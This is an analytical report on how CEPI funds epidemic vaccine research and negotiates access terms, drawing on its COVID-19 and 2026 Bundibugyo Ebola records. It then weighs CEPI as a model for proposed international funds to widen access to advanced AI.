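# CEPI as a model for jointly funded international AI safety and access institutions

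## What CEPI is and how it is funded

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an Oslo-based partnership of governments and charities that funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. Proposals for international AI bodies, such as a Frontier AI Collaborative to widen access to advanced AI, use health funds as precedents. Among the large health funds, CEPI is the one that pays for research.

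### Why no market pays for epidemic vaccines

A company that develops a vaccine against Lassa fever or Nipah virus has almost nobody to sell it to. Before an outbreak, few governments will buy doses against a disease that may not come, and most of the people at risk live in countries that cannot pay enough to cover the research. An outbreak creates demand, but the demand ends with the outbreak, and a vaccine normally takes years to develop. A trial to show that a vaccine protects people must also take place while the disease is spreading, so a developer needs a candidate ready for an outbreak whose timing nobody can predict.

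The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people, by the Norwegian government's count. Candidate vaccines already existed, including one that Canadian government scientists had developed a decade earlier. But according to Wellcome's *CEPI can develop new vaccines to fight epidemics*, nobody had tested them for safety in people, which delayed trials of whether they worked. In reviews of the epidemic, experts then called for a new system of collective funding.

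CEPI launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 18 January 2017. Its founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome (a medical research charity in London) and the Forum itself. The initial $460 million came from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome (CEPI, 2017). Norway contributed about $115 million. The two charities promised $100 million each over five years (Fortune, 2017), so philanthropy accounted for more than two-fifths of the initial sum. CEPI planned to reach a total of $1 billion within five years, as CIDRAP News reported in *New $460 million effort takes aim at MERS, Lassa, Nipah*.

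### Push funding, pull funding and the other health funds

A funder can make up for a missing market with push or pull funding. Push funding is money paid in advance for research and development, whatever the result. Pull funding is money promised for a finished product, such as a commitment to buy a vaccine at a set price. The main difference is who bears the loss when the science fails. The funder bears it under push funding because it has already paid for the research, while the developer bears it under pull funding because the funder pays only if there is a product to buy.

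The best-known pull scheme belongs to Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which finances the purchase and delivery of vaccines in lower-income countries. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for manufacturers that agreed to supply them cheaply over the long term. Pneumococcal disease kills a roughly predictable number of children each year, so Gavi could estimate how many doses it would want, but nobody can do the same for a Nipah vaccine. Small biotechnology firms also struggle to pay for clinical trials when the money is only promised for later.

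CEPI relies on push funding. In its 2027–2031 strategy, it describes its focus as early research and development and leaves long-term pull tools (advance purchase agreements, pooled procurement, volume guarantees) to other institutions. It does not set immunisation policy or coordinate delivery, and it depends on partners for disease surveillance. When it expects a vaccine to be licensed, it plans the transition with organisations such as Gavi. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has little involvement in this process. It finances national programmes against those three diseases, based on plans that countries submit.

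The arrangement is weakest at the handover, because CEPI's funding for a vaccine can end before anyone has promised to buy it. By the end of 2031, CEPI plans to bring one vaccine, against Lassa fever, to its first licence, and to take three others, against Nipah, MERS and Rift Valley fever, only as far as Phase 2a, a mid-stage trial of safety and immune response. Any further development depends on future demand, sufficient data and partners who will share the cost.

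CEPI is also by far the smallest of the three funds. At Gavi's summit in June 2025, donors pledged more than €7.7 billion towards a budget of €10.2 billion for 2026–2030 (European Council, *World leaders recommit to immunisation amid global funding shortfall*, 2025). On 12 October 2025, the Global Fund (2025) welcomed a German pledge of €1 billion to its replenishment, a fundraising round that covers several years, and CEPI (2025) announced a German pledge of €100 million.

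### From a pledge to a contract

CEPI cannot levy dues. Each of its more than 30 backers decides how much to give, for how long and on what terms, and these have varied from the start. In Wellcome's early tally, Japan, Germany, Norway, Canada and the two charities had committed money for several years, while Australia, Belgium and the UK had each given for a single year. Vaccine programmes commonly run for five years, so if CEPI funds one with single-year gifts, it risks losing the money partway through.

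Donors also differ in how tightly they earmark their money. CEPI can spend core contributions anywhere in its portfolio, but other contributions are restricted to a particular purpose. Of the €590 million that Germany gave between 2017 and 2025, €430 million was for work on COVID-19. Some support hardly passes through CEPI. The European Commission's early contribution of €250 million was "in kind", meaning that the Commission would back relevant projects through its own research programmes.

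Some donors pay CEPI directly, and others pay into a World Bank trust fund, which transfers the money to CEPI but does not choose the projects. Money also reaches CEPI through the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a body that governments set up in 2006 to raise money for Gavi. Governments sign binding pledges to pay IFFIm over many years. IFFIm sells bonds to private investors against those pledges, passes on the proceeds at once, and redeems the bonds with the governments' later payments. In 2019 IFFIm raised 600 million Norwegian kroner for CEPI this way. The method suits research, which needs cash early, and a binding pledge is harder to abandon than an ordinary one. However, it raises no money beyond the pledges, which must also cover the interest on the bonds.

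CEPI's board has twelve voting members. Four represent investors (CEPI's word for its donors), and eight are independent members with backgrounds in areas such as science, industry and public health. All investors sit on a separate council, which nominates the four investor representatives and must approve any single investment above $100 million. Because donors are a minority on the board, no government can use its vote to direct a grant to its own laboratories. Donors' main influence comes from the conditions they attach to their contributions and from deciding how much to give next.

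CEPI usually starts by issuing a call for proposals on a disease or a technology. Developers apply, outside scientists review the applications, and CEPI examines the applicants' finances and capacity before negotiating a contract, which includes conditions on access for poorer countries. The contract divides the work into stages, and CEPI reviews the results of each stage before deciding whether to fund the next. This limits the loss on a failing candidate to the money already spent on it.

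The headline figures for CEPI's grants are maximums, and actual spending can be much lower. In an early Lassa contract, for example, CEPI gave the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, a non-profit developer, $10.4 million for the first phase of its project, with options to invest up to $54.9 million over five years, including a stockpile. Wellcome put CEPI's commitments to its first nine partnerships at over $280 million, but the nine sums reach that total only if the Lassa project is counted at its full $54.9 million. Most of the other contracts were also for "up to" a stated amount.

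### Three funding periods

CEPI's first period ran from 2017 to 2021. It had raised $740 million of its $1 billion target by the time those nine contracts were in place. In March 2020 it appealed for $2 billion for COVID-19 alone. Nearly three-quarters of Germany's contributions over nine years went to COVID-19, which gives an idea of how far the emergency distorted CEPI's income.

CEPI sought $3.5 billion for 2022–26. Donors who met in London in March 2022 pledged about $1.5 billion, less than half of that, even though the pandemic was still going on. CEPI says it has mobilised more than $4.25 billion over its first decade.

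The third period, CEPI 3.0, covers 2027–2031. Its central aim is the 100 Days Mission, which is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. CEPI proposed this goal in 2021, and the G7 and G20 have since endorsed it. The first mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 took just under a year to reach authorisation. Updated versions for new strains took as little as two to three months, because regulators and manufacturers already knew the technology. CEPI plans to build that familiarity before the next virus appears.

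When CEPI launched the strategy in February 2026, it put the full cost at $3.6 billion, counted $1.1 billion as secured and asked for the remaining $2.5 billion. Much of the secured sum is not new. Devex, a news outlet on international development, reported that it included early pledges and money carried over from earlier Gates Foundation and Wellcome funding for existing vaccine programmes. CEPI announced two further commitments in May (CEPI, 2026) and three more in September (CEPI, 2026).

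| Donor | Announced | Pledge | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | May 2026 | €73.7 million | For 2026 and 2027, so only part falls in the new period |
| Singapore | May 2026 | $12 million | For 2027–2030 |
| Norway | September 2026 | $106 million (1 billion kroner) | For the 2027–2031 strategy |
| United Kingdom | September 2026 | Up to $134 million (£100 million) | For the 2027–2031 strategy |
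| Ethiopia | September 2026 | No separate figure | Continues earlier support |

CEPI describes the September pledges as new funding for CEPI 3.0, so they count towards the $2.5 billion. Norway and the UK alone make up the whole $240 million of the announcement, which is 9.6% of the money sought. Singapore's pledge and half of the EU's bring the new money to roughly $290 million, or about 12%. No further pledge seems to have followed by early December 2026. With the $1.1 billion included, CEPI then had under two-fifths of what its strategy costs, less than a month before the period was due to begin. (CEPI's releases still give the sum it is seeking as $2.5 billion, but that is the target of the whole appeal and not what remains.)

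Norway's $106 million is slightly less in dollars than the $115 million it promised at CEPI's launch in 2017, even before adjusting for nine years of inflation. The UK's new ceiling is more than a third below the £160 million it promised in 2022. Germany's €100 million through to 2030 works out at about €20 million a year, slightly more than the roughly €18 million a year it had been giving apart from COVID-19 money. Its earlier total of €590 million was much larger because it included that money.

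The United States was not a founder of CEPI and appears in neither the May nor the September announcement. Congress voted money for CEPI after COVID-19 began, to be paid through the aid agency USAID, which the administration shut down in 2025. Gavi has had a partial reprieve. The US government has said it intends to release $600 million that Congress had appropriated for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 but that had not reached Gavi.

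American funding decisions affect more than CEPI's own budget, because CEPI's vaccines draw on research that other agencies pay for. In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress on the 100 Days Mission, found in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* that investment in pandemic countermeasures was declining and depended heavily on a small number of funders. It judged the mission's target still out of reach in many areas. According to its *Fifth Implementation Report*, sharp cuts in health and research budgets and the closure of major US programmes have disrupted work on vaccines, treatments and tests. The accompanying *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* reports that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and that most candidates are stuck in the first phase of human trials.

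### What donors gain from a pool, and what it cannot guarantee

The case for pooling funds is clearest in CEPI's COVID-19 record. CEPI supported 14 vaccine candidates, four of which received the World Health Organization's emergency use listing. A government funding one of the 14 at random would probably have chosen a vaccine that was never listed, whereas a government contributing to CEPI's whole portfolio helped fund all four that were.

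CEPI is using the same approach in the current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is caused by the Bundibugyo virus and has no licensed vaccine. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September 2026. CEPI is backing five vaccine candidates that use different technologies. The fifth, from the Egyptian company Minapharm, is to receive up to $16.5 million, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

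Sharing the cost matters most to small contributors. Singapore's $12 million pledge is about a third of one percent of the CEPI 3.0 budget. On its own, it would not cover the full price of even one Phase 1 programme like the Minapharm one. Singapore's health minister said when announcing the pledge that a very small country's efforts had to fit into a larger global effort.

The shared benefit that makes a pooled fund attractive also makes it easy to leave to others. If CEPI develops a vaccine that stops an outbreak, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing. No treaty obliges anyone to contribute, and a finance minister can cut a preparedness budget without visible harm that year. Advocates cite estimates of what a pandemic would cost, but these vary too widely to settle how much a government should pay. Wellcome once warned of up to $600 billion in a decade, while CEPI now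 cites an average of more than $700 billion a year.

CEPI's figures only partly support the common claim that such funding rises and falls with public attention. The emergency of 2020 brought in very large sums, mostly for the emergency itself, and afterwards loyal donors such as Germany and Norway went back to giving about what they had before. Attention alone did not raise that level in 2026. The September pledges came during the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record and in the week of a United Nations meeting on pandemics, but covered less than a tenth of the appeal. More pledges may follow, since donors need not all commit before a period begins, but the US position and the smaller British pledge make this hard to count on.

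A shortfall this large affects which virus families CEPI can work on. CEPI plans to cover about three-quarters of the families that experts rank as the highest risk. It says full funding could help it take on three others that are now outside its scope, including the Orthomyxoviridae, the family that includes influenza.

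## What CEPI's contracts secured for poorer countries

Even when public money pays for a vaccine, the doses can go to whichever government offers the most. CEPI tries to prevent this through its contracts. It aims for equitable access, which it defines as vaccines first reaching the people who need them to end an outbreak, whether or not they can pay. It also accepts that the manufacturer needs a sustainable price. These aims conflict when a developer has richer customers waiting, and critics and defenders of CEPI's access policy have argued mostly about how much CEPI should insist on before it signs.

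### The access policy and its revision

CEPI's board approved its first access policy on 20 February 2017, a month after CEPI launched. It set requirements on matters such as pricing and intellectual property. Large vaccine companies objected, and at the end of 2018 the board adopted a shorter policy that states principles and leaves the terms to each negotiation.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that vaccinates people in outbreaks, attacked the revision in *The Wrong Prescription for Vaccine Access* (August 2019). MSF objected that CEPI had given up firm commitments on affordable prices and left access to negotiations that outsiders could not see. Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, who included CEPI's chief executive and general counsel, defended the change in *Finding equipoise* (*Vaccine*, 2020). They argued that CEPI had to balance access against developers' willingness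 to take part, since it can secure no doses from a company that refuses to sign.

The disagreement is about how CEPI should bargain over access. A fixed minimum stops its negotiators from trading access away, but some developers will refuse it. CEPI can keep working with those developers under a flexible policy, but the access it secures then depends on its bargaining power.

COVID-19 tested the flexible version little more than a year after its adoption. In 2021 CEPI commissioned the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, to review its COVID-19 contracts. The review, published in April 2022 (CEPI, 2022), supports part of MSF's concern. The reviewers found that the wording on access ranged from supply "regardless of ability to pay" to a promise that the developer would "suffer no financial loss" in any market. They thought all the wordings were consistent with CEPI's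 mission, but warned that they could produce different outcomes and suggested that CEPI revisit the policy's language.

### The contract tools

*The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* (2023), by the review team of Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, later described the tools in more detail. Some contracts tied the price to the buyer's income. CureVac, a German mRNA company, had to offer lower prices to poorer countries. It also could not charge more than the lowest price it gave any other buyer of a similar volume in a country of similar income. SK bioscience of South Korea, Gritstone and Shanghai Zerun were to charge the cost of production plus a percentage that each company would negotiate with Gavi. A cost-based price protects buyers from paying a premium in a shortage, but somebody has to check the company's costs.

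CEPI also negotiated claims on doses, because a low price is of little use if other buyers have already ordered everything a factory can make. Developers generally had to give COVAX the first chance to buy the output that CEPI had funded. COVAX was the scheme that CEPI, Gavi and the World Health Organization (WHO) led to buy and share COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX's claim was limited by CEPI's share of the funding, so a government that paid for more of the work could claim more of the doses.

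If a developer fails to deliver, the public health licence lets CEPI hand the funded work to another company, which can then finish developing the vaccine or make it. Halabi and colleagues report no case in which CEPI did this during the pandemic. The licence may still influence a partner's behaviour, though a replacement manufacturer would need the original company's know-how as well as the legal right to continue the work.

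The staged payments that limit CEPI's losses also give it leverage over its partners. A joint committee of CEPI and the partner follows the work between stages, and its duties include access. The O'Neill reviewers found that in practice the committee was sometimes one person from each side, and that its meetings were largely about operations. They recommended that CEPI make one of its own people specifically responsible for access and raise the subject at least once a quarter.

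CEPI also requires its partners to publish data and results openly. The reviewers found dozens of papers that credited CEPI's funding, many in leading journals, but could not tell whether anyone at CEPI was responsible for checking that partners complied. Some contracts also had financial terms under which CEPI could, for example, receive a percentage of a partner's revenue. Dynavax, which makes an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response), received an interest-free loan that it had to repay only out of sales.

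### Who gave the best terms

The O'Neill team read 28 agreements with 17 partners, along with board minutes and companies' filings to the US securities regulator. It also held ten interviews with nine people, all CEPI staff or members of CEPI's Equitable Access Committee. It interviewed no developers and no governments that received vaccines, a weakness Halabi and colleagues acknowledge. Because the contracts are confidential, other researchers cannot easily repeat the work. The review's praise for CEPI's "robust commitment" to access therefore deserves some caution. Its criticisms are more persuasive, because CEPI paid for the review and had little reason to want criticism.

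Its central finding is that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and from newer and smaller biotechnology companies. Larger companies such as Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi could deal directly with wealthy governments, which promised better returns and attached fewer conditions. So the flexible policy worked best with the partners that needed CEPI most, but they usually could not supply the world quickly.

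Timing weakened CEPI's position further. CEPI split its early COVID-19 funding into two kinds of agreement. Step 1 agreements paid out quickly so that work could start, with only a broad expectation that access terms would follow. Step 2 agreements provided much more money and set firm terms, including the public health licence, staged payment and a dispute procedure.

People at CEPI disagreed about this arrangement. Some told the reviewers that in an emergency CEPI had to back any promising candidate, because there can be no equitable access without a vaccine. Others thought CEPI could have demanded modest concessions at the start, before anyone knew the price or volume. The second view seems right for some of the terms. For example, CEPI and a company can agree that CEPI's rights will survive a takeover before they know the vaccine's price, and the reviewers recommended that future Step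 1 agreements cover changes of ownership.

By April 2022, only one vaccine with a Step 2 agreement had received the WHO emergency use listing required for distribution through COVAX, so CEPI's strongest contracts applied mainly to vaccines that were not yet available.

### Moderna, Novavax and AstraZeneca

CEPI signed its Step 1 agreement with Moderna on 23 January 2020, when the world had 581 confirmed COVID-19 cases. It invested just under $1 million and never signed a Step 2 agreement. Moderna's vaccine became one of the most successful of the pandemic, but CEPI had no firm claim on the doses. A tougher contract might not have changed much, because Moderna could easily have done without such a small sum and the US government was soon offering far more.

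Novavax, then a small American company with no licensed vaccine, signed a Step 1 agreement with CEPI on 20 March 2020 and a Step 2 agreement on 11 May. CEPI was one of the first investors in Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine and provided up to $399 million. It also reserved factory capacity at SK bioscience that Novavax could use. The terms, as agreed, were close to what CEPI's access policy was meant to achieve. But WHO did not list the vaccine until December 2021, at the end of the year when poorer countries were most short of doses.

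CEPI's agreement with AstraZeneca, dated 4 June 2020, covered manufacturing and supply. CEPI had already funded work on the University of Oxford's vaccine technology for other diseases, including MERS, which helped Oxford turn quickly to COVID-19. Oxford then licensed its vaccine to AstraZeneca, which agreed to give priority to low- and middle-income countries and to make no profit during the pandemic. CEPI's own contract let it audit AstraZeneca's no-profit calculation.

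By 16 November 2021 AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied two billion doses, about two-thirds of them to low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The O'Neill reviewers call this vaccine CEPI's most visible success apart from its part in setting up COVAX. COVAX had delivered only a little over 175 million of the two billion doses, or about 9%. Much of the rest went to India, a lower-middle-income country that had given more than a billion COVID-19 vaccinations by then, mostly with the Serum Institute of India's version of the vaccine. The two-thirds figure therefore shows that the vaccine was cheap and that many factories could make it, but it is weaker evidence of how well CEPI's contracts served countries with no manufacturer of their own.

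Halabi and colleagues write that Oxford's agreement with CEPI shaped the terms of AstraZeneca's commitment to a no-profit price, but they attribute the commitment largely to pressure from the university and its supporters.

### COVAX against its own targets

COVAX was meant to bring rich and poor countries into one buying pool. Wealthier governments would pay for their own doses and get access to a wide range of vaccines, in case the ones they had backed failed. Their orders would also help COVAX buy for 92 poorer economies at subsidised prices. The plan depended on wealthy governments buying through the pool, and few did.

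Most wealthy countries dealt directly with manufacturers. By March 2021 the US government had contracts for more than a billion doses, all for its own population, or about three per person. As of that May, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given nearly 85% of all vaccinations. Export limits made the shortage worse. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India for its early supply, and in March 2021 India held back exports to deal with its own epidemic.

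COVAX aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021. According to Halabi and colleagues, it had shipped about 1.1 billion by 15 January 2022 and 1.72 billion by 15 September 2022.

People died because of the delay. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022), from Imperial College London, estimated that vaccines from all sources, not only COVAX, prevented 7.4 million deaths in the countries eligible for COVAX's subsidised doses. It also estimated that vaccination would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had reached COVAX's target of covering 20% of its population. Bloomberg reported an estimate that the AstraZeneca vaccine alone saved more than six million lives worldwide in its first year. Both estimates of lives saved come from models that compare what happened with a world without the vaccines, so they are much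 less certain than the counts of doses.

CEPI could not have prevented most of this, because it had no power over export bans and could not stop a rich government from outbidding COVAX. But it did decide which candidates to fund, what to ask for in Step 1 agreements and how closely to monitor its partners. It could also have insisted on knowing more about partners' deals with other buyers, which the O'Neill reviewers thought necessary for its access rights to work. Halabi and colleagues suggest making future agreements three-way, so that the developer's government also accepts CEPI's rights. That would address the main weakness of the COVID-19 contracts, if governments were willing to sign in advance.

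### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

CEPI's contracts are being tested again in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO declared the Bundibugyo ebolavirus outbreak an international emergency on 17 May 2026, when no vaccine against the virus was in clinical development. Lurie and Kelland report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that CEPI issued its first contracts within two weeks and that two candidates entered Phase 1 trials within 11 weeks. No vaccine had been approved by the hundredth day, 25 August.

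The outbreak has far outpaced the trials. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that by 30 November, 197 days after the declaration, the DRC had over 12,100 confirmed cases, about two-thirds more than in mid-September, and nearly 6,000 deaths. None of CEPI's five candidates has been licensed.

| Developer | Technology | CEPI's funding | Latest reported stage |
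|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford and Serum Institute of India | Modified chimpanzee adenovirus | Initially up to $8.6 million | Entered the efficacy trial on 30 November |
| Moderna | mRNA | Up to $50 million | Phase 1 began in August; doses are in the DRC for the efficacy trial |
| IAVI | Modified livestock virus (rVSV), also the basis of the licensed Ebola vaccine | Initially up to $3.2 million | Preparing to manufacture trial doses (August) |
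| Public Health Vaccines | rVSV | No separate figure; a US government agency shares the cost | Not yet in human trials (August) |
| Minapharm | Weakened poxvirus | Up to $16.5 million | Preclinical work, with a Phase 1 trial planned in Africa (August) |

The efficacy trial, Tumaini, began in October with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against a related Ebola virus. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that the trial offers vaccination to people who have been in contact with a confirmed case. Some of the people at greatest risk can therefore get a candidate vaccine before anyone knows whether it works. MSF, which criticised CEPI's access policy in 2019, is helping to run the trial.

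CEPI should be in a stronger bargaining position than in 2020, because rich countries are not competing to buy a Bundibugyo vaccine and Moderna is receiving about fifty times as much from CEPI as it did for COVID-19. But outsiders cannot tell what CEPI has obtained in return. All its contracts for the candidates include access provisions, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). When it announced the first three, CEPI (2026) described only a shared commitment to "rapid, affordable supply", and used the same phrase for Minapharm's candidate. The announcements give no price formula, guaranteed number of doses or licence terms. During COVID-19, CEPI at least published a regularly updated summary of the access provisions in its contracts.

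The stock of doses is easier to check. The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine for trials and wider use, and India has no Bundibugyo epidemic that would give it a reason to keep them. Money for purchases also came earlier than in 2020. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* reports that by 5 June Gavi had approved up to $40 million to encourage manufacturers to invest in production before they were sure of a market.

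Research money has been harder to find. Lurie and Kelland write that at day 100 CEPI still needed $128 million in emergency funding, and that late-stage trials would face delays without faster funding. The United States committed $50 million to CEPI for this outbreak, though it was missing from the pledges for CEPI's next five-year period.

In June The Independent Panel, first set up to review the world's response to COVID-19, called for clarity on how successful Bundibugyo vaccines would reach the people who need them. CEPI, Gavi, WHO, UNICEF and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention published a plan on 19 November, six months into the emergency. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) lists the plan's recommendations, several of which concern problems that COVAX also faced. Governments and manufacturers must keep disputes over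 legal liability from delaying supply, and countries must be ready to authorise and deliver the doses. The partners still have to explain how they would divide the vaccine if the outbreak spread beyond the DRC.

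## A joint fund for access to advanced AI

Rich countries received most of the early COVID-19 vaccines because they could pay more and had signed contracts first. Advocates of an AI access fund expect advanced AI to spread just as unequally, but they disagree about what the fund should buy. It could pay for the use of leading companies' models, for computer chips, or for the electricity, skills and data that a country needs to make much use of either.

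### The Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes four possible international bodies, including a Frontier AI Collaborative. Its eleven authors came from universities and from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies whose products the Collaborative might buy.

The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies. Member states and development programmes would pool their money to buy access to leading developers' models or pay the developers to build something more suitable. The Collaborative would set prices that poorer users could afford, and work with local businesses, charities and governments to learn what people needed.

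Ho and colleagues give three reasons why the market alone might not provide access to advanced AI. A commercial model may work badly in some languages, or reflect values that do not suit every society. It may cost too much. A company protecting its trade secrets may also let outsiders query a model but not examine or modify it, which rules out some socially useful work.

The second purpose is more speculative. The Collaborative could offer its technology to countries that join a governance regime by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to limit its military use. Members could also use advanced models for defence, for example to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

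Ho and colleagues cite Gavi and the Global Fund as precedents for spreading a useful technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's bank of nuclear fuel as a precedent for holding a dangerous one. They do not mention CEPI, and no other prominent AI proposal takes it as a model. Gavi is a more natural model than CEPI because it pays for products that already exist, as the Collaborative mostly would. Only the Collaborative's option of funding new technology for neglected groups resembles CEPI's work.

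### A buyers' club for chips, and other ways to share

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) has proposed a much closer copy of Gavi. The idea came from a 2024 meeting in Bellagio, the Italian town where researchers had discussed pooled vaccine buying in 1999. ITS Rio's *Against the Risk of Monopoly, a Global Partnership* (2024) proposes that countries combine their purchasing power to get AI chips more cheaply and quickly. A fuller draft, *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, is undated, but it must have been written between September 2024, the date of a United Nations (UN) report it cites, and February 2025, when it suggests a launch in Paris.

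The draft borrows several of Gavi's methods: multi-year pledges, bonds backed by those pledges, and co-financing, under which a country pays a larger share as its economy grows. Regional hubs would hold the computing power and train people to use it. In 2025 ITS Rio took the plan to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting, hoping to turn it into a prototype (Internet Governance Forum, *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025). According to Digital Watch's summary, speakers discussed whether countries needed their own hardware or whether remote access might be enough, and suggested that people with poor connections could reach AI tools through WhatsApp. The plan does not seem to have launched.

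Gavi's pool lowers prices because it offers vaccine makers a large and predictable market that they would otherwise lack, but chip makers already have such a market. Chips also go out of date, unlike a vaccine against a stable virus. ITS Rio reports that the computing power used for AI doubles every six months. If that continued for five years, a cluster able to train a leading model at the start would have about a thousandth of the capacity needed at the end. The alliance could still help with smaller models and university research. India is trying something similar with public money. Its government plans to deploy more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure and has proposed a platform, Maitri, for shared access (Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026).

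Countries could share more than chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three approaches. Countries could share the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and expertise; access to finished systems, as the Collaborative would; or the proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from them. Sharing proceeds leaves the most choice to the recipient, which could spend the money on clinics if it needs them more than AI.

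Dennis and colleagues raise five difficulties with sharing AI. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, or impossible to arrange because the main actors want different things. It may put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Leading states may hold technology back for strategic reasons, or use it to pressure weaker countries. The worry about pressure applies to the Collaborative's second purpose, since rewarding countries for joining a governance regime also penalizes those that stay out. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects such as basic digital infrastructure.

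### Lessons from nine development funds

In February 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Financing the AI Triad*, a comparison of existing funds by Velasco, Adan and colleagues. The paper reviews funding schemes in health, climate, infrastructure and technology, then examines nine large funds, including Gavi and the Global Fund but not CEPI. Velasco and colleagues chose funds that differed in sector and mandate, reasoning that any feature the successful ones shared might also suit AI.

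They identified five such features: shared control with independent review, local ownership of plans, predictable funding, measured results and protection against fraud. From these they derived rules for an AI fund. No contributor would have more than 20% of the votes. Donors would replenish the fund every three to five years, and it would keep a year's spending in reserve. Each country would submit an investment plan and get its first twelve months of funding after an independent review. Later payments would depend on progress.

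In their comparison, Velasco and colleagues also identified two ways funds go wrong. The first is capture by companies that profit from the fund's spending. They write that pharmaceutical representatives on Gavi's board kept pricing data opaque, and warn that large technology firms could dominate an AI fund in a similar way. For computing power, they would limit any one supplier to 25% of purchases. The same limit on models would require at least four developers, but the strongest public models come from three. The second danger is dependence on a few donors whose priorities shift. They cite the 50 donors who supplied 92% of one Global Fund replenishment, but this is weak evidence because 50 is not a small number.

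Velasco and colleagues call their principles hypotheses because nobody yet has long-term data on AI funds in poorer countries. Their nine cases are also all established "flagship" funds, and without comparable failures to set against them, it is hard to know whether the five features caused their success. An obvious failure to study would be Gavi's predecessor, the Children's Vaccine Initiative, which ITS Rio describes as short of money and at odds with the World Health Organization.

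### The UN's Global Fund for AI

In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments then asked Secretary-General António Guterres for financing options. In July 2025 he proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion (United Nations, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, 2025).

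The fund would help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy, over two to four years. It would close once it had met its goals. It is much less ambitious than the Collaborative because it would teach countries to adapt existing models rather than negotiate for access to the most advanced ones.

Contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion was that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would have to process $2 trillion of such transactions to raise $1 billion. Guterres also suggested issuing bonds modelled on those that raise money for Gavi, and paying by results, as the Global Fund does.

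The fund has progressed slowly. Later in 2025 Guterres promised consultations with governments and potential donors (United Nations). In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). This comparison holds only for companies with revenue above $300 billion. In July he still said he would soon present recommendations (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). He is now leaving office after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). As of early December 2026, more than two years after the original recommendation, no government seems to have pledged money.

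American support for a more ambitious body looks unlikely. In September 2026 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). He was not discussing the fund, but a Collaborative that offered access in return for joining a governance regime would need the cooperation of American companies, and their government opposes such regimes. New proposals continue to appear, including *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks.

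### What a fund could offer a leading lab

Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is nearly five times what CEPI needs for five years.

| Sum | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CEPI's 2027–2031 strategy | $3.6 billion | Less than two-fifths secured |
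| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | Proposed initial commitment |
| Current AI, a fund for open datasets and tools | $400 million | Initial commitment announced in Paris in 2025 |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Proposed in Kigali in April 2025 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $17 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | About $895 billion | Mostly for computing and infrastructure |

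A fund of CEPI's size that spent its whole budget on Anthropic's models would provide about 1% of the company's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company would welcome such a customer but have little reason to accept its terms on pricing or access. Anthropic also made an operating loss in that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Discounted use would take capacity that the company was already struggling to afford. CEPI got its best terms from small firms that needed its money, and no leading lab is in that position.

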